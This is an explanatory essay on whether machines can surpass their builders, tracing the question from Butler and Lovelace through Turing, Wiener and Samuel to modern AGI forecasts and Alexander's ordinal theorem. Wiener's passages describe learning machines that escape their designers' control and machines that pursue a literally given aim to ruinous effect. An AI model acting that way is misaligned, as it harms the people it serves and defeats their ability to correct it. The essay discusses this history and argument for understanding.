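# Whether machines can become more intelligent than their builders, and why experts thought it was far off

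## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering concerned with making machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. One of its oldest questions, which predates the computer, is whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Newcomers often doubt it, reasoning that a machine does what its builder made it do and so could not come to understand anything the builder does not. Others think the answer is already yes, since a calculator beats its designers at arithmetic.

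People who debate this question usually mean different things by its terms. "More intelligent" can mean better at one skill or at nearly all of them. A "builder" is whoever designs, programs or trains the machine, which can be one person or a company with thousands of staff.

### Who asked it

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read *The Origin of Species*, signed it "Cellarius". He compared the lever and the wedge with the machinery of a great steamship and observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants ever had. He concluded that people were "creating our own successors" and would one day find themselves "the inferior race". In his account, no inventor intends this. Machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much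 as animals are shaped by natural selection, so each generation of machines improves on the last. Butler expected the machines to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need someone to feed, mend and reproduce them. He then called for the destruction of every machine on earth, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude to machines had already begun.

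Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, found Butler's worry also in Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator marvels at "machines making machines". They also describe a paper that Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, presented to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867 on how one might construct a machine that learns. Its brain would consist of wheels joined by bands. A band would tighten whenever the two wheels it joined turned at the same moment, linking things that had happened together. The machine could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall's paper was not printed until 1994, so it influenced nobody who later built learning machines.

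George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879) presents the question as a quarrel between the narrator and his friend Trost. The narrator fears machines that will "transcend and finally supersede us". Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body, that each new one needs new human skill to make and run it, and that "when we cease, they cease". The narrator answers that machines need less tending as they improve, and that every invention brings more conditions into play than its inventor foresaw. Trost loses his temper and says the narrator would think otherwise if he had ever understood how a real machine works. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on this late piece of Eliot's, Helen Small argues that it anticipated how people would argue about machines more than it anticipated the machines themselves.

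Victorian writing about machines was mostly about power, reproduction and supremacy. Intelligence became the central concern once computers existed. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He found the words too loose to settle by definition, so he replaced the question with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wanted to allow a machine that a team of engineers had got working by experiment, even if they couldn't describe how it worked. In a slightly later talk, quoted in *Irony with a Point*, a study of his tone, he thought it probable that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked his letter. The study takes Turing to have been joking and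 serious at once.

During the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and argued that it could. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that the man in the street believes nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, and that this belief should be "rejected in its entirety". He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", but expected that for a long time there would always be some level of thinking at which the brain did better. Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good defined a machine without this limit, which would surpass everyone at everything, including the design of machines.

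### Written rules and trained programs

Turing described a machine that works even though its engineers cannot explain how, and Wiener was confident that machines go beyond their designers' limits. Both ideas depend on a difference between two ways of making a program.

In a hand-written program, the programmer thinks of and writes every rule. For example, a shop's website adds up the basket and removes the postage charge if the total is over fifty pounds. When the website does something odd, somebody can find the line of code that caused it. The program may still surprise its author, because rules interact.

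The builder of a trained program writes a procedure that sets most of the program's adjustable numbers. The builder also supplies examples or a score, and the procedure repeatedly changes the numbers in whatever direction improves the results.

Draughts (checkers, in America) shows the difference on a small scale. Wiener describes a simple game-playing machine that rates each possible move by a handful of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and mobility, meaning how freely the pieces can move. Each factor gets a numerical weight, and the machine plays the move with the highest total:

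score = (weight for pieces × pieces gained) + (weight for mobility × change in mobility)

Suppose the programmer sets the weights by hand at 10 for pieces and 1 for mobility. Move A wins a piece but loses four units of mobility, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. Move B wins no piece but adds three units of mobility, so it scores 3, and the machine plays A. Between games, a learning machine works out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost or drew. If that review raises the weight for mobility to 3, move A scores 10 − 12 = −2 and move B scores 9, so the machine now plays B. The programmer chose the factors and the method of review, but the preference for B came from the games, and the programmer may well think it a mistake.

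Arthur Samuel of IBM had built a draughts program on these lines. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program after 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. It was given the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but was not told how much each mattered or whether it was good or bad. Wiener, who put the time at 10 to 20 hours, added that such machines were still clumsy in the endgame because they used one strategy for the whole game, which no longer worked well when the board was nearly empty.

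Samuel still had to name the factors. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, explained the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's more radical hope for a machine that would sort shapes into classes even if its builder had no prior understanding of those classes. A programmer can define a square exactly, as a pattern on a grid of points, and write a program to recognise it, but Rosenblatt wanted his machine to work without any such definition. His design, the perceptron, joined a grid of on-off sensors at random to a layer of middle units. A middle unit with x active exciting connections and y active inhibiting ones gave an output of (x − y) × v, where v was the unit's current "value". The experimenter showed the machine a shape and chose which of two response units would send back a signal, which raised v in the middle units attached to that response unit. After enough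 shapes, the machine would tell squares from circles using thousands of values that no one had specified.

Good thought this was reasonable to try but was unimpressed by the results so far. Rosenblatt appeared to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good had heard only a rumour about the squares and circles. The approach eventually prevailed, and today's chatbots run on language models with billions of adjustable numbers. Their builders choose the data, the overall design and the scoring, and training sets the numbers.

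Good also defined learning in a way that fits all these machines. Something that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. Samuel's program did this by changing its weights. A program that also improved its method of changing them would be doing what Good called learning of type II, and higher types can be defined in the same way.

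Training a program leaves its builder knowing less about how it works. As Wiener put it, designers and operators lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Training does not by itself make a program clever. Many trained programs are poor, and a calculator is unbeatable at arithmetic even though all its rules were written in advance.

### What "more intelligent than its builder" can mean

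Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* gives one common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. It also mentions a definition that lists traits, including reasoning, planning, learning and communicating. Either works in ordinary conversation, but neither provides a way to compare a machine with its builder, and that comparison can go wrong in at least four ways.

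A narrow system performs well at one task or a few related ones, such as chess. General intelligence is the ability to perform well across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Under the definition based on many environments, a narrow system scores low no matter how good it is at its one task. People can therefore watch a program defeat a champion and say, without contradicting themselves, that it is not intelligent.

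"More intelligent than its builders" can mean more intelligent than one person, a team, or humanity as a whole. Samuel's program had only one builder to beat, Samuel himself. A machine built by a company may have hundreds of specialists behind it, and to surpass them as a team it would have to beat each one in their own field and also match what they can do by pooling their knowledge. Surpassing humanity is harder still. No single person could make a modern computer chip starting from ore and sand, so a machine could outdo every individual alive and still fall well short of what people achieve together. Writers switch between these standards without saying so. Good's "any man however clever" sets the standard at individuals, while Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, asks what anyone could say about a system "far more intelligent than the collective human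 species".

A machine might outdo its builder through better judgement, or only through speed and stamina. Computers forget little, need no sleep and make no slips in arithmetic. Wiener saw that this alone would let them outdo people at tasks "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". He still thought it dangerous, because a person who understands what a machine is doing only after it has finished cannot correct it. One way to try to separate speed from judgement is to ask whether the builder, given unlimited time, would have reached the same answer. If so, the machine was only faster.

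The test doesn't reliably separate greater intelligence from greater speed, though, because a patient person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the steps of any program by hand. If a chess program examines a million positions a second, a person checking one position a second would need eleven and a half days, without sleep, to reproduce one second of its work. At that ratio, "merely quicker" is a strange description of the difference between the two players, and the program's play looks like good judgement to the person facing it.

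Whether a machine is more intelligent than its builder depends partly on whether it is judged by its best performance or by its reliability. A machine may solve a problem that its builder can't, then fail at one the builder finds easy. It may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. METR, a measurement group, therefore reports a success rate along with the difficulty of the task. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes at a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported METR's May 2026 figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model as 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. The same model has a longer horizon at a lower required rate, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. The rate matters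 even more when tasks build on each other. If failures are independent, a worker who gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps without error only 33% of the time, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time does so 95% of the time.

### The definitions that forecasters use

Most published predictions about machines overtaking people rest on one of a few definitions, and these settle the four points above in different ways.

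Good's definition is the most demanding about intellect. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, from History of Information, quotes his 1965 paper, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must be far better than the best person in every intellectual field. The definition sets no limit on cost and requires no physical skill. The usual word now is superintelligence, for a machine far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. "Practically all" is slightly weaker than Good's "all", so a machine could still qualify if humans kept one odd advantage, perhaps in judging poetry. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, adopted Good's definition and treated superhuman intellect as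 the essence of the change ahead, and ordinary technical progress as something lesser.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers using two definitions, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, the group told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A hospital that keeps human surgeons out of loyalty, or because the law requires it, therefore does not count against either milestone.

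These two definitions are broader than Good's because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house and folding laundry. A superintelligence without hands would not meet them, and neither would one that cost more to run than the people it replaced. They are also milder, because a machine only has to be better by any margin, and it is unclear whether "human workers" means the best workers or typical ones.

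The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. Its 2026 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much more specific. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people use AI to get better at their jobs. The forecast is for when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists.

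A footnote to the same results defines the arrival of AGI differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it compares the system with the best person rather than the 90th percentile used in the main text, but it is looser on coverage and cost. Both definitions are attached to LEAP's dates for AGI, which matters to anyone quoting them.

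None of these definitions mentions the builder, and they differ on whether a machine that meets them must outperform its builder. Full automation of labor includes the occupation of AI researcher, one of four jobs the survey asked about separately, so under FAOL a machine can do its builder's job better than the builder. LEAP's AGI is a lower bar. The engineers who train the leading systems presumably include many people above the 90th percentile of their profession, and a system could meet the main definition while those engineers were still better at their own jobs.

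Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. A job is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or very nearly able, to do every job. Yet in all three AI Impacts surveys that asked about both, respondents' forecast for FAOL was more than sixty years later than their forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the FAOL question came after others about particular occupations, including one that asked respondents to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Respondents also may not think of jobs as bundles of tasks. Because the gap is so large, any single forecast date is best read alongside the exact question that produced it.

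### Four cases

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone, including its designers. A machine can therefore surpass every human at one task without surpassing people at everything. The calculator's designers understood every step it takes and could do each one on paper. Hardly anyone calls it more intelligent than its designers, apparently because it does only one thing and makes no choices.

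A chess program that beats its programmers has to choose between moves in positions that none of them foresaw, and it chooses better than they would. In 1960 Wiener credited chess machines with only "a respectable amateur game". By 1996 IBM's Deep Blue had taken a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom nobody on the team that built it could have hoped to beat. Speed explains some of this, as the arithmetic about positions per second shows, but a grandmaster who loses to such a program loses because its moves are better. The program can do nothing except play chess, but within chess it clearly has better judgement than its builders.

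A machine that thought exactly as its builder does, with the same knowledge and blind spots, but a thousand times faster would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. It would beat its builder at nearly every kind of thinking done to a deadline, but would have no advantage without one. It would make the builder's mistakes sooner, though it would also have time to check its work far more often. Its speed would help little with work that waits on the outside world, such as growing a crop or running a medical trial. Against a team the result is less clear, because a thousand people would put in as many hours of thought as the machine in the same time, and they would know different things and notice each other's errors. Such a machine need not be Good's ultraintelligent machine, because its builder may not be very clever.

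Pupils commonly surpass their teachers, and every field that has advanced contains some who did. They learn what the teacher knows, add what they get from books, other people and their own practice, and end up with better judgement in the subject. The teacher's ability therefore does not limit the pupil's. The comparison with machines is imperfect, because the teacher did not make the pupil's brain, and a sceptic can say that the extra ability was there from birth. A trained program falls between the calculator and the pupil, since its builder designs the system that learns, but much of what it learns comes from the data.

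| Case | Range | Whom it surpasses | Judgement or speed | Reliability | More intelligent than its builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | One task | Everyone | Speed and accuracy | Very high | No, only better at arithmetic |
| Chess program | One game | Its programmers; the strongest programs beat everyone | Judgement, much of it won through speed | High at chess | Yes at chess, no in general |
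| Builder's mind, a thousand times faster | Nearly all thinking | The builder, perhaps the team, not humanity | Speed | The builder's own, with more time for checking | Yes against a deadline, no without one |
| Pupil and teacher | Usually one field | The teacher | Judgement | Varies with the pupil | Yes in that field, but the teacher did not build the pupil |

The chess program refutes the claim that nothing can surpass its maker at intellectual work. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that any machine will have better judgement than its builders across nearly all subjects, and can deny it with more confidence when "builders" means a whole team or all of humanity. The most common reason for the denial is that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, a view Wiener encountered among ordinary people.

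## The argument that a machine holds only what its builder put in

The belief that Wiener met among ordinary people amounts to a short argument:

1. An effect cannot contain more than its cause.
2. The builder is the whole cause of the machine.
3. So the machine cannot contain more intelligence than the builder.

Anyone who accepts both premises can rule out a machine more intelligent than its builder without knowing any engineering. The conclusion would apply to every machine, however it is built. But the argument also assumes that a mind contains a certain amount of intelligence, as a jug contains water, and neither premise states this.

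### Descartes's causal principle

The principle about causes and effects is much older than computers. In 1641 the French philosopher René Descartes, in *Meditations*, held that the "total and efficient cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He asked where an effect could get its reality if not from its cause, and how the cause could give what it did not have. He concluded that something cannot come from nothing, and that what is more perfect cannot come from what is less perfect. Reality in this sense has degrees. A substance, such as a stone, has more of it than a quality, such as the stone's shape, and an infinite substance has more than a finite one.

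Whatever is in the effect must be in the cause either "formally", in the same form, or "eminently", in a higher form, so the cause does not have to resemble the effect. An explanatory note in a plain-English edition of Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* gives the example of God, who is not hot but can heat things because he contains heat in a higher form.

Descartes used the principle in a proof of God's existence. He was finite but had an idea of an infinite being, so he argued that the idea must have come from something infinite. In his replies to critics, he wrote that if someone has the idea of an extraordinarily complex machine, that idea also needs a cause. The person may have seen such a machine, may know a great deal about mechanics, or may be intelligent enough to discover the design with no prior knowledge. In each case, all the complexity in the idea must exist in its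 cause, formally or eminently.

The subtle inventor is a problem for anyone who uses the principle against intelligent machines, because the inventor began with only the ability to arrive at the design. If that ability counts as containing the design in a higher form, then builders contain everything they ever manage to build, and the principle sets no limit on what they will manage. If a cause must instead have the same property as its effect, to at least the same degree, then the principle does set a limit but is false, because two cold hands grow warm when they rub together.

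Some of Descartes's contemporaries objected that the sun, the rain and the earth are lifeless, yet produce flies and plants. Descartes answered that not knowing what causes flies is no reason to doubt a principle that is evident to reason. He added that anything in an effect that its cause lacked would have come from nothing. The critics were wrong about flies, which come from eggs, but evolution is a better example of the same kind.

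Descartes thought that no body can think, so in his view a machine has no intelligence to compare with anyone's. He therefore could not have used the principle to rank machines below their builders.

### What Lovelace claimed

People who argue that everything in a machine comes from its builder usually cite Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Punched cards like those of a Jacquard loom would have controlled which operations it performed and in what order. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace, an English mathematician, warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical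 truth.

People now run together three claims under her name:

- a machine originates nothing;
- a machine never surprises its maker;
- a machine cannot outperform its maker.

Lovelace made only the claim about originating, but it is still often confused with other claims. In *Can I Say, Now Machines Can Think?*, Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues (2023) attribute to her the view that machines lack originality, creativity and the ability to generate ideas independently, and they treat surprise as a variant of the same objection. As part of their answer, they asked an image generator for a fourteenth-century girl working on a desktop in her room, and the program added details they had not mentioned, such as a window and a chair. This may show that a program can surprise its user, but the user did not build it, and the picture does not show whether the program does anything better than its builders.

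Lovelace's own notes contain good evidence that a machine which originates nothing can still outperform people. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, because it needed only the right series of operations. She thought that people might be unable to reach some results with any accuracy, and gave the Moon's orbit as an example. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the disturbances in it. They disagreed about whether 14 of these were positive or negative, and their figures matched exactly for only 101. Lovelace believed that most such errors arose in the calculation and that the engine would eliminate them. She also suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on.

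Her longest example is a set of instructions for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. The engine would find each number from the ones before it by solving the same equation again with a larger n. In her numbering, the first three rounds are:

n = 1: 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ = 1/6

n = 2: 0 = −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃, so B₃ = −1/30

n = 3: 0 = −5/14 + 3B₁ + 5B₃ + B₅, so B₅ = 1/42

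The instructions stay the same as n grows. At n = 15 the answer is 8,615,841,276,005/14,322. The person who writes the instructions has ordered the engine to produce that number, almost certainly without knowing what it is.

A machine that only follows orders can beat the person who gave them at calculation because it is faster and more accurate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) that a chess program might well defeat its designer for the same reasons, despite its chief weakness, an inability to learn from its mistakes. If losing annoyed the designer enough, he could change the program to make it play worse, so he would have complete control over its rules even though he was the weaker player.

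Whether a machine surprises its maker is also a separate question from whether it outperforms its maker. A calculator outperforms its maker but hardly ever surprises anyone, and a program full of errors can surprise its maker constantly without outperforming anyone.

### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Goncalves (2020) argues that the paper's imitation game came out of a scientific controversy involving Turing, the physicist Douglas Hartree and others. Hartree had quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949, adding that it did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", perhaps by acquiring something like a conditioned reflex and building on it. Turing agreed. He wrote that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could do this, and no obligation to claim that they could. But he argued that Babbage's Analytical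 Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with the right program and enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could think for itself, the Analytical Engine could in a sense have done so too.

He also considered variants of the objection, including the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that people cannot be certain their own work is original either, because it may have grown out of what a teacher taught them or come from following well-known general principles. A test of originality strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude people.

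Turing answered the complaint that machines never surprise anyone by saying that they surprised him "with great frequency". He would hastily assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when a person or a book causes it. This is the weaker part of his case, because a mistake about a voltage shows only that Turing was careless, and even something as simple as a loose wire can surprise people.

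His explanation of why people deny that machines can surprise them is much stronger. They assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. If this were true, anyone who learned the rules of chess would at once know the best move in every position, and a machine that worked out consequences would add nothing.

Elsewhere in the paper, in reply to a different objection, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The example shows that a very small program can baffle people who see only its replies. But Turing had the program and could have worked out an answer by hand, so the example does not show that the program baffled its author.

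In his other reply to Lovelace, Turing guessed that a program able to play the imitation game well would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Changes to the design would correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing expected this to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

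Part of the teaching would use rewards, which would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which would make it less likely to. Teaching this way alone would be far too slow, because the amount of information the machine received could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The teacher would therefore also give it orders in a symbolic language. Turing had taught a few things to one such machine, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

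Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore found it strange to claim that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. He also saw a puzzle in how learning could change a machine's rules of operation, since those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only less ambitious rules that hold temporarily. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States.

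A defender of Lovelace can accept all this, because the machine learned by following someone's instructions. But those instructions no longer describe what the machine has learned, just as the Constitution doesn't list the laws that Congress has passed.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later, in *Science* on 6 May 1960, Wiener cited Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel, as evidence that machines can go beyond their designers. Such programs, he wrote, escape from the "completely effective control" of the person who made them. He credited them with originality both in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and in the weights they gave to different features of the game. He conceded that people may in principle eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that this might take years or even generations, by which time it would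 be too late to correct the machine.

In Wiener's examples of harm, the machine pursues exactly the aim that somebody gave it, not a purpose of its own. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, the unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped. A machine that learns strategy from war games with badly chosen rules may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener therefore urged people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

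Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main part of his reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

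Samuel's "nothing comes out" makes more sense as a claim about aims than about skill, because his own published result was a program that played a better game than he could. Samuel gave the program the goal of winning, and it chose moves to serve that goal. Wiener did not deny this, but he and Samuel disagreed about how reassuring it was. Samuel thought a machine was harmless in this respect because it had no intentions except the ones people gave it. Wiener's genies, by contrast, were dangerous because they took wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", one of the stories he mentions, a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after factory machinery kills the son.

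Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical will is also less forced than he made it sound. The mechanical alternative would not have troubled Turing, because he thought nobody could ever establish that human behaviour does not follow laws. Others hold that people have wills even though their actions have ordinary physical causes. The origin of an intention also does not settle whose it is. A child's intentions come from inheritance and upbringing, but few people would say they belong to the parents.

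Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on an early paper of Wiener's, calling it level-headed and contrasting it with later ones, including the one in *Science*. He feared that recent developments would have made Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" even greater.

Wiener had returned to the question in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface he dated August 1963. He asked whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". He took the problem from the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, whom he made. The contest would be absurd if the creator knew everything and could do anything. Similarly, people find noughts and crosses dull because they know its complete theory. Nobody had a complete theory of draughts in 1963, so the game was still a real contest, even between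 a program and the man who wrote it. Samuel lost to his own program, which he could have avoided if he had already known everything it would come up with.

### Evolution, children and a simple search

Evolution is the hardest case for the principle that an effect cannot contain more than its cause, because it produced intelligent people from single-celled organisms that had virtually no intelligence. Variation and natural selection, which Wiener described as a kind of learning by the race, need no mind to direct them.

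A religious believer can answer that God guided the process, so people did have an intelligent cause. But if God can be part of the cause of people, he can be part of the cause of machines, so the builder's intelligence is no longer the limit. Someone else might answer that the physical world contained intelligence in a higher form all along, but in that sense silicon and electricity may contain it too. Neither answer gives a reason to think that a machine must be less intelligent than its builder.

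For parents and children, the main problem is the idea of a whole cause. If parents were the whole cause of a child's mind, and the principle held, no child could be more intelligent than its parents, yet many are. Descartes denied that his parents had produced him as a thinking thing. He held that they had only "implanted certain dispositions in the matter" that his mind inhabited, and that the mind itself came from God. One can reject his view of the soul and still agree that parents are only part of the cause. A child's genes are a new combination that neither parent had, and teachers, friends and books add a great deal later.

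Builders are also only part of the cause. The logician Kurt Gödel remarked that people build machines from given material rather than creating them out of nothing. For a language model, that material includes an enormous amount of text, most of which its builders did not write and have never read. A model can learn medicine from this text even if none of its builders is a doctor.

A defender of the argument can stretch the word "builder" to include everyone who wrote the text, designed the chips or worked out the mathematics. This makes the premise more plausible but leaves a much weaker conclusion, that a machine cannot exceed what all those people have between them. A machine could stay within that limit and still surpass each of them individually. Descartes considered whether his ideas of God's different perfections might each have come from a different cause. He rejected this because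 he held that the perfections form a unity, and that the idea of this unity had to come from the same cause as the ideas of the perfections themselves. His reason does not carry over to a machine's abilities, since nobody supposes that skill at medicine and skill at chess must come from the same source.

The claim that the builder is the whole cause of what a machine does is strongest for a hand-written program, whose author chose every rule. Yet even such a program can find an answer its author did not write into it. Turing's paper includes the small problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can start at 51 and try each number in turn. It rejects 51, because 5 + 1 = 6 and 6² = 36. On the thirty-first try it reaches 81, where 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81, and stops.

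The programmer set the aim and the procedure. The answer follows from them, so in Samuel's sense the programmer put it in, even if he did not know what it was. In this case he could find it himself in a few minutes. If there were a trillion candidates to try, he could not check them all in a lifetime, though the program would be the same length and he would understand it just as well.

Turing thought of learning as a search of this kind, for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. The teacher has to be able to recognise good behaviour or score it, but doesn't have to be capable of it. Plenty of people can tell who won a game of chess without being able to play as well as the players. Ashby had similarly argued that selection could enable a machine to surpass its designer.

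The argument therefore uses "contain" in two senses. A program's rules and inputs contain its results in the way that axioms contain theorems, and a person can know all the axioms of geometry but hardly any of its theorems. The conclusion that a machine cannot become more intelligent than its builder follows only if the builder contains the results in the second sense, by knowing them or being able to reach them unaided.

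Samuel was right that his program's aim came from him, and a builder who chooses a bad aim is responsible for it. But a builder can choose both the aim and the procedure without knowing what the procedure will find. The procedure may still find nothing good, because the candidates it searches are poor or the score is badly chosen, and most programs are far less intelligent than the people who wrote them.

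## Mathematical arguments for a limit

Mathematical logic offers stricter versions of the idea that a builder must be more intelligent than its machine. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) proved that a designer that knows enough about its product always ranks above it on a certain scale of intelligence. Alexander took this as a reason to doubt Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one.

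### Alexander's theorem

The theorem is about an imaginary reasoner called a "knowing agent". Alexander pictures it as a machine shut in an empty room, listing statements forever. He treats the agent as nothing more than this list, so "knowing" a statement means having it on the list. The list contains only true statements, including every purely logical truth. If "A" and "if A then B" are both on it, so is "B", however long the chain of deductions becomes. Because the agent is a machine, some computer program could print the whole list.

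Alexander ranks these agents with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first one larger than every whole number is ω (omega), which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, eventually ω + ω, and much larger ordinals.

He represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints. The program "End" stops without printing anything, so it stands for 0. A program that prints only "End" stands for 1, and a program that prints only that program stands for 2. A short loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, without ever stopping, stands for ω. A program that prints only the loop stands for ω + 1.

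Some programs don't stand for any ordinal. A program that prints itself, for example, would have to stand for an ordinal larger than itself. To be sure that a program stands for an ordinal, an agent has to know something about everything the program will print. Alexander argues that finding programs for larger and larger ordinals takes creativity and the ability to spot patterns, as in going from writing 0, 1 and 2 separately to writing the loop. He therefore defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose programs the agent knows to stand for ordinals.

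Suppose a machine recognises the programs for 0, 1, 2 and every other whole number, but no others. Its level is ω. Suppose also that its designer knows its code and knows that it is truthful, meaning that everything on its list is true. The designer can then reason as follows:

1. Using the machine's code, I can write a program P that prints every program the machine would ever list as standing for an ordinal.
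2. The machine is truthful, so every program that P prints really does stand for an ordinal.
3. P therefore stands for an ordinal too, the smallest one above all of those, which is ω.

Knowing a program for ω puts the designer's level at ω + 1 or higher. The same reasoning works whatever the machine's level is, because P always represents exactly that level. The designer only has to put the machine's code inside P and reason about the result, without running the machine or waiting for its list.

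If each machine designs the next in this way, the levels fall with every generation, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. The first step down from ω must land on a whole number, because only whole numbers are smaller than ω. If it lands on a million, at most a million steps remain. A sequence that starts at ω + ω might drop to ω + 1,000,000 and take a million steps to reach ω, but the next step must again land on a whole number. Fractions are different, since 1, ½, ¼ and so on can shrink without end. A line of machines, each of which knows the code and truthfulness of the next, must therefore stop after a finite number of generations. The conclusion holds even if one rejects Alexander's measure of intelligence, because it depends only on what each machine knows about the next.

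The logician W. N. Reinhardt showed that an agent cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful. A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful.

### Whether real builders meet the conditions

Alexander's theorem limits a machine because of what its builder knows, whereas Descartes's principle limited it because the builder caused it. Under the theorem, someone who had no part in making the machine would also outrank it if they knew its code and knew that it was truthful, while a builder who lacked either piece of knowledge might not.

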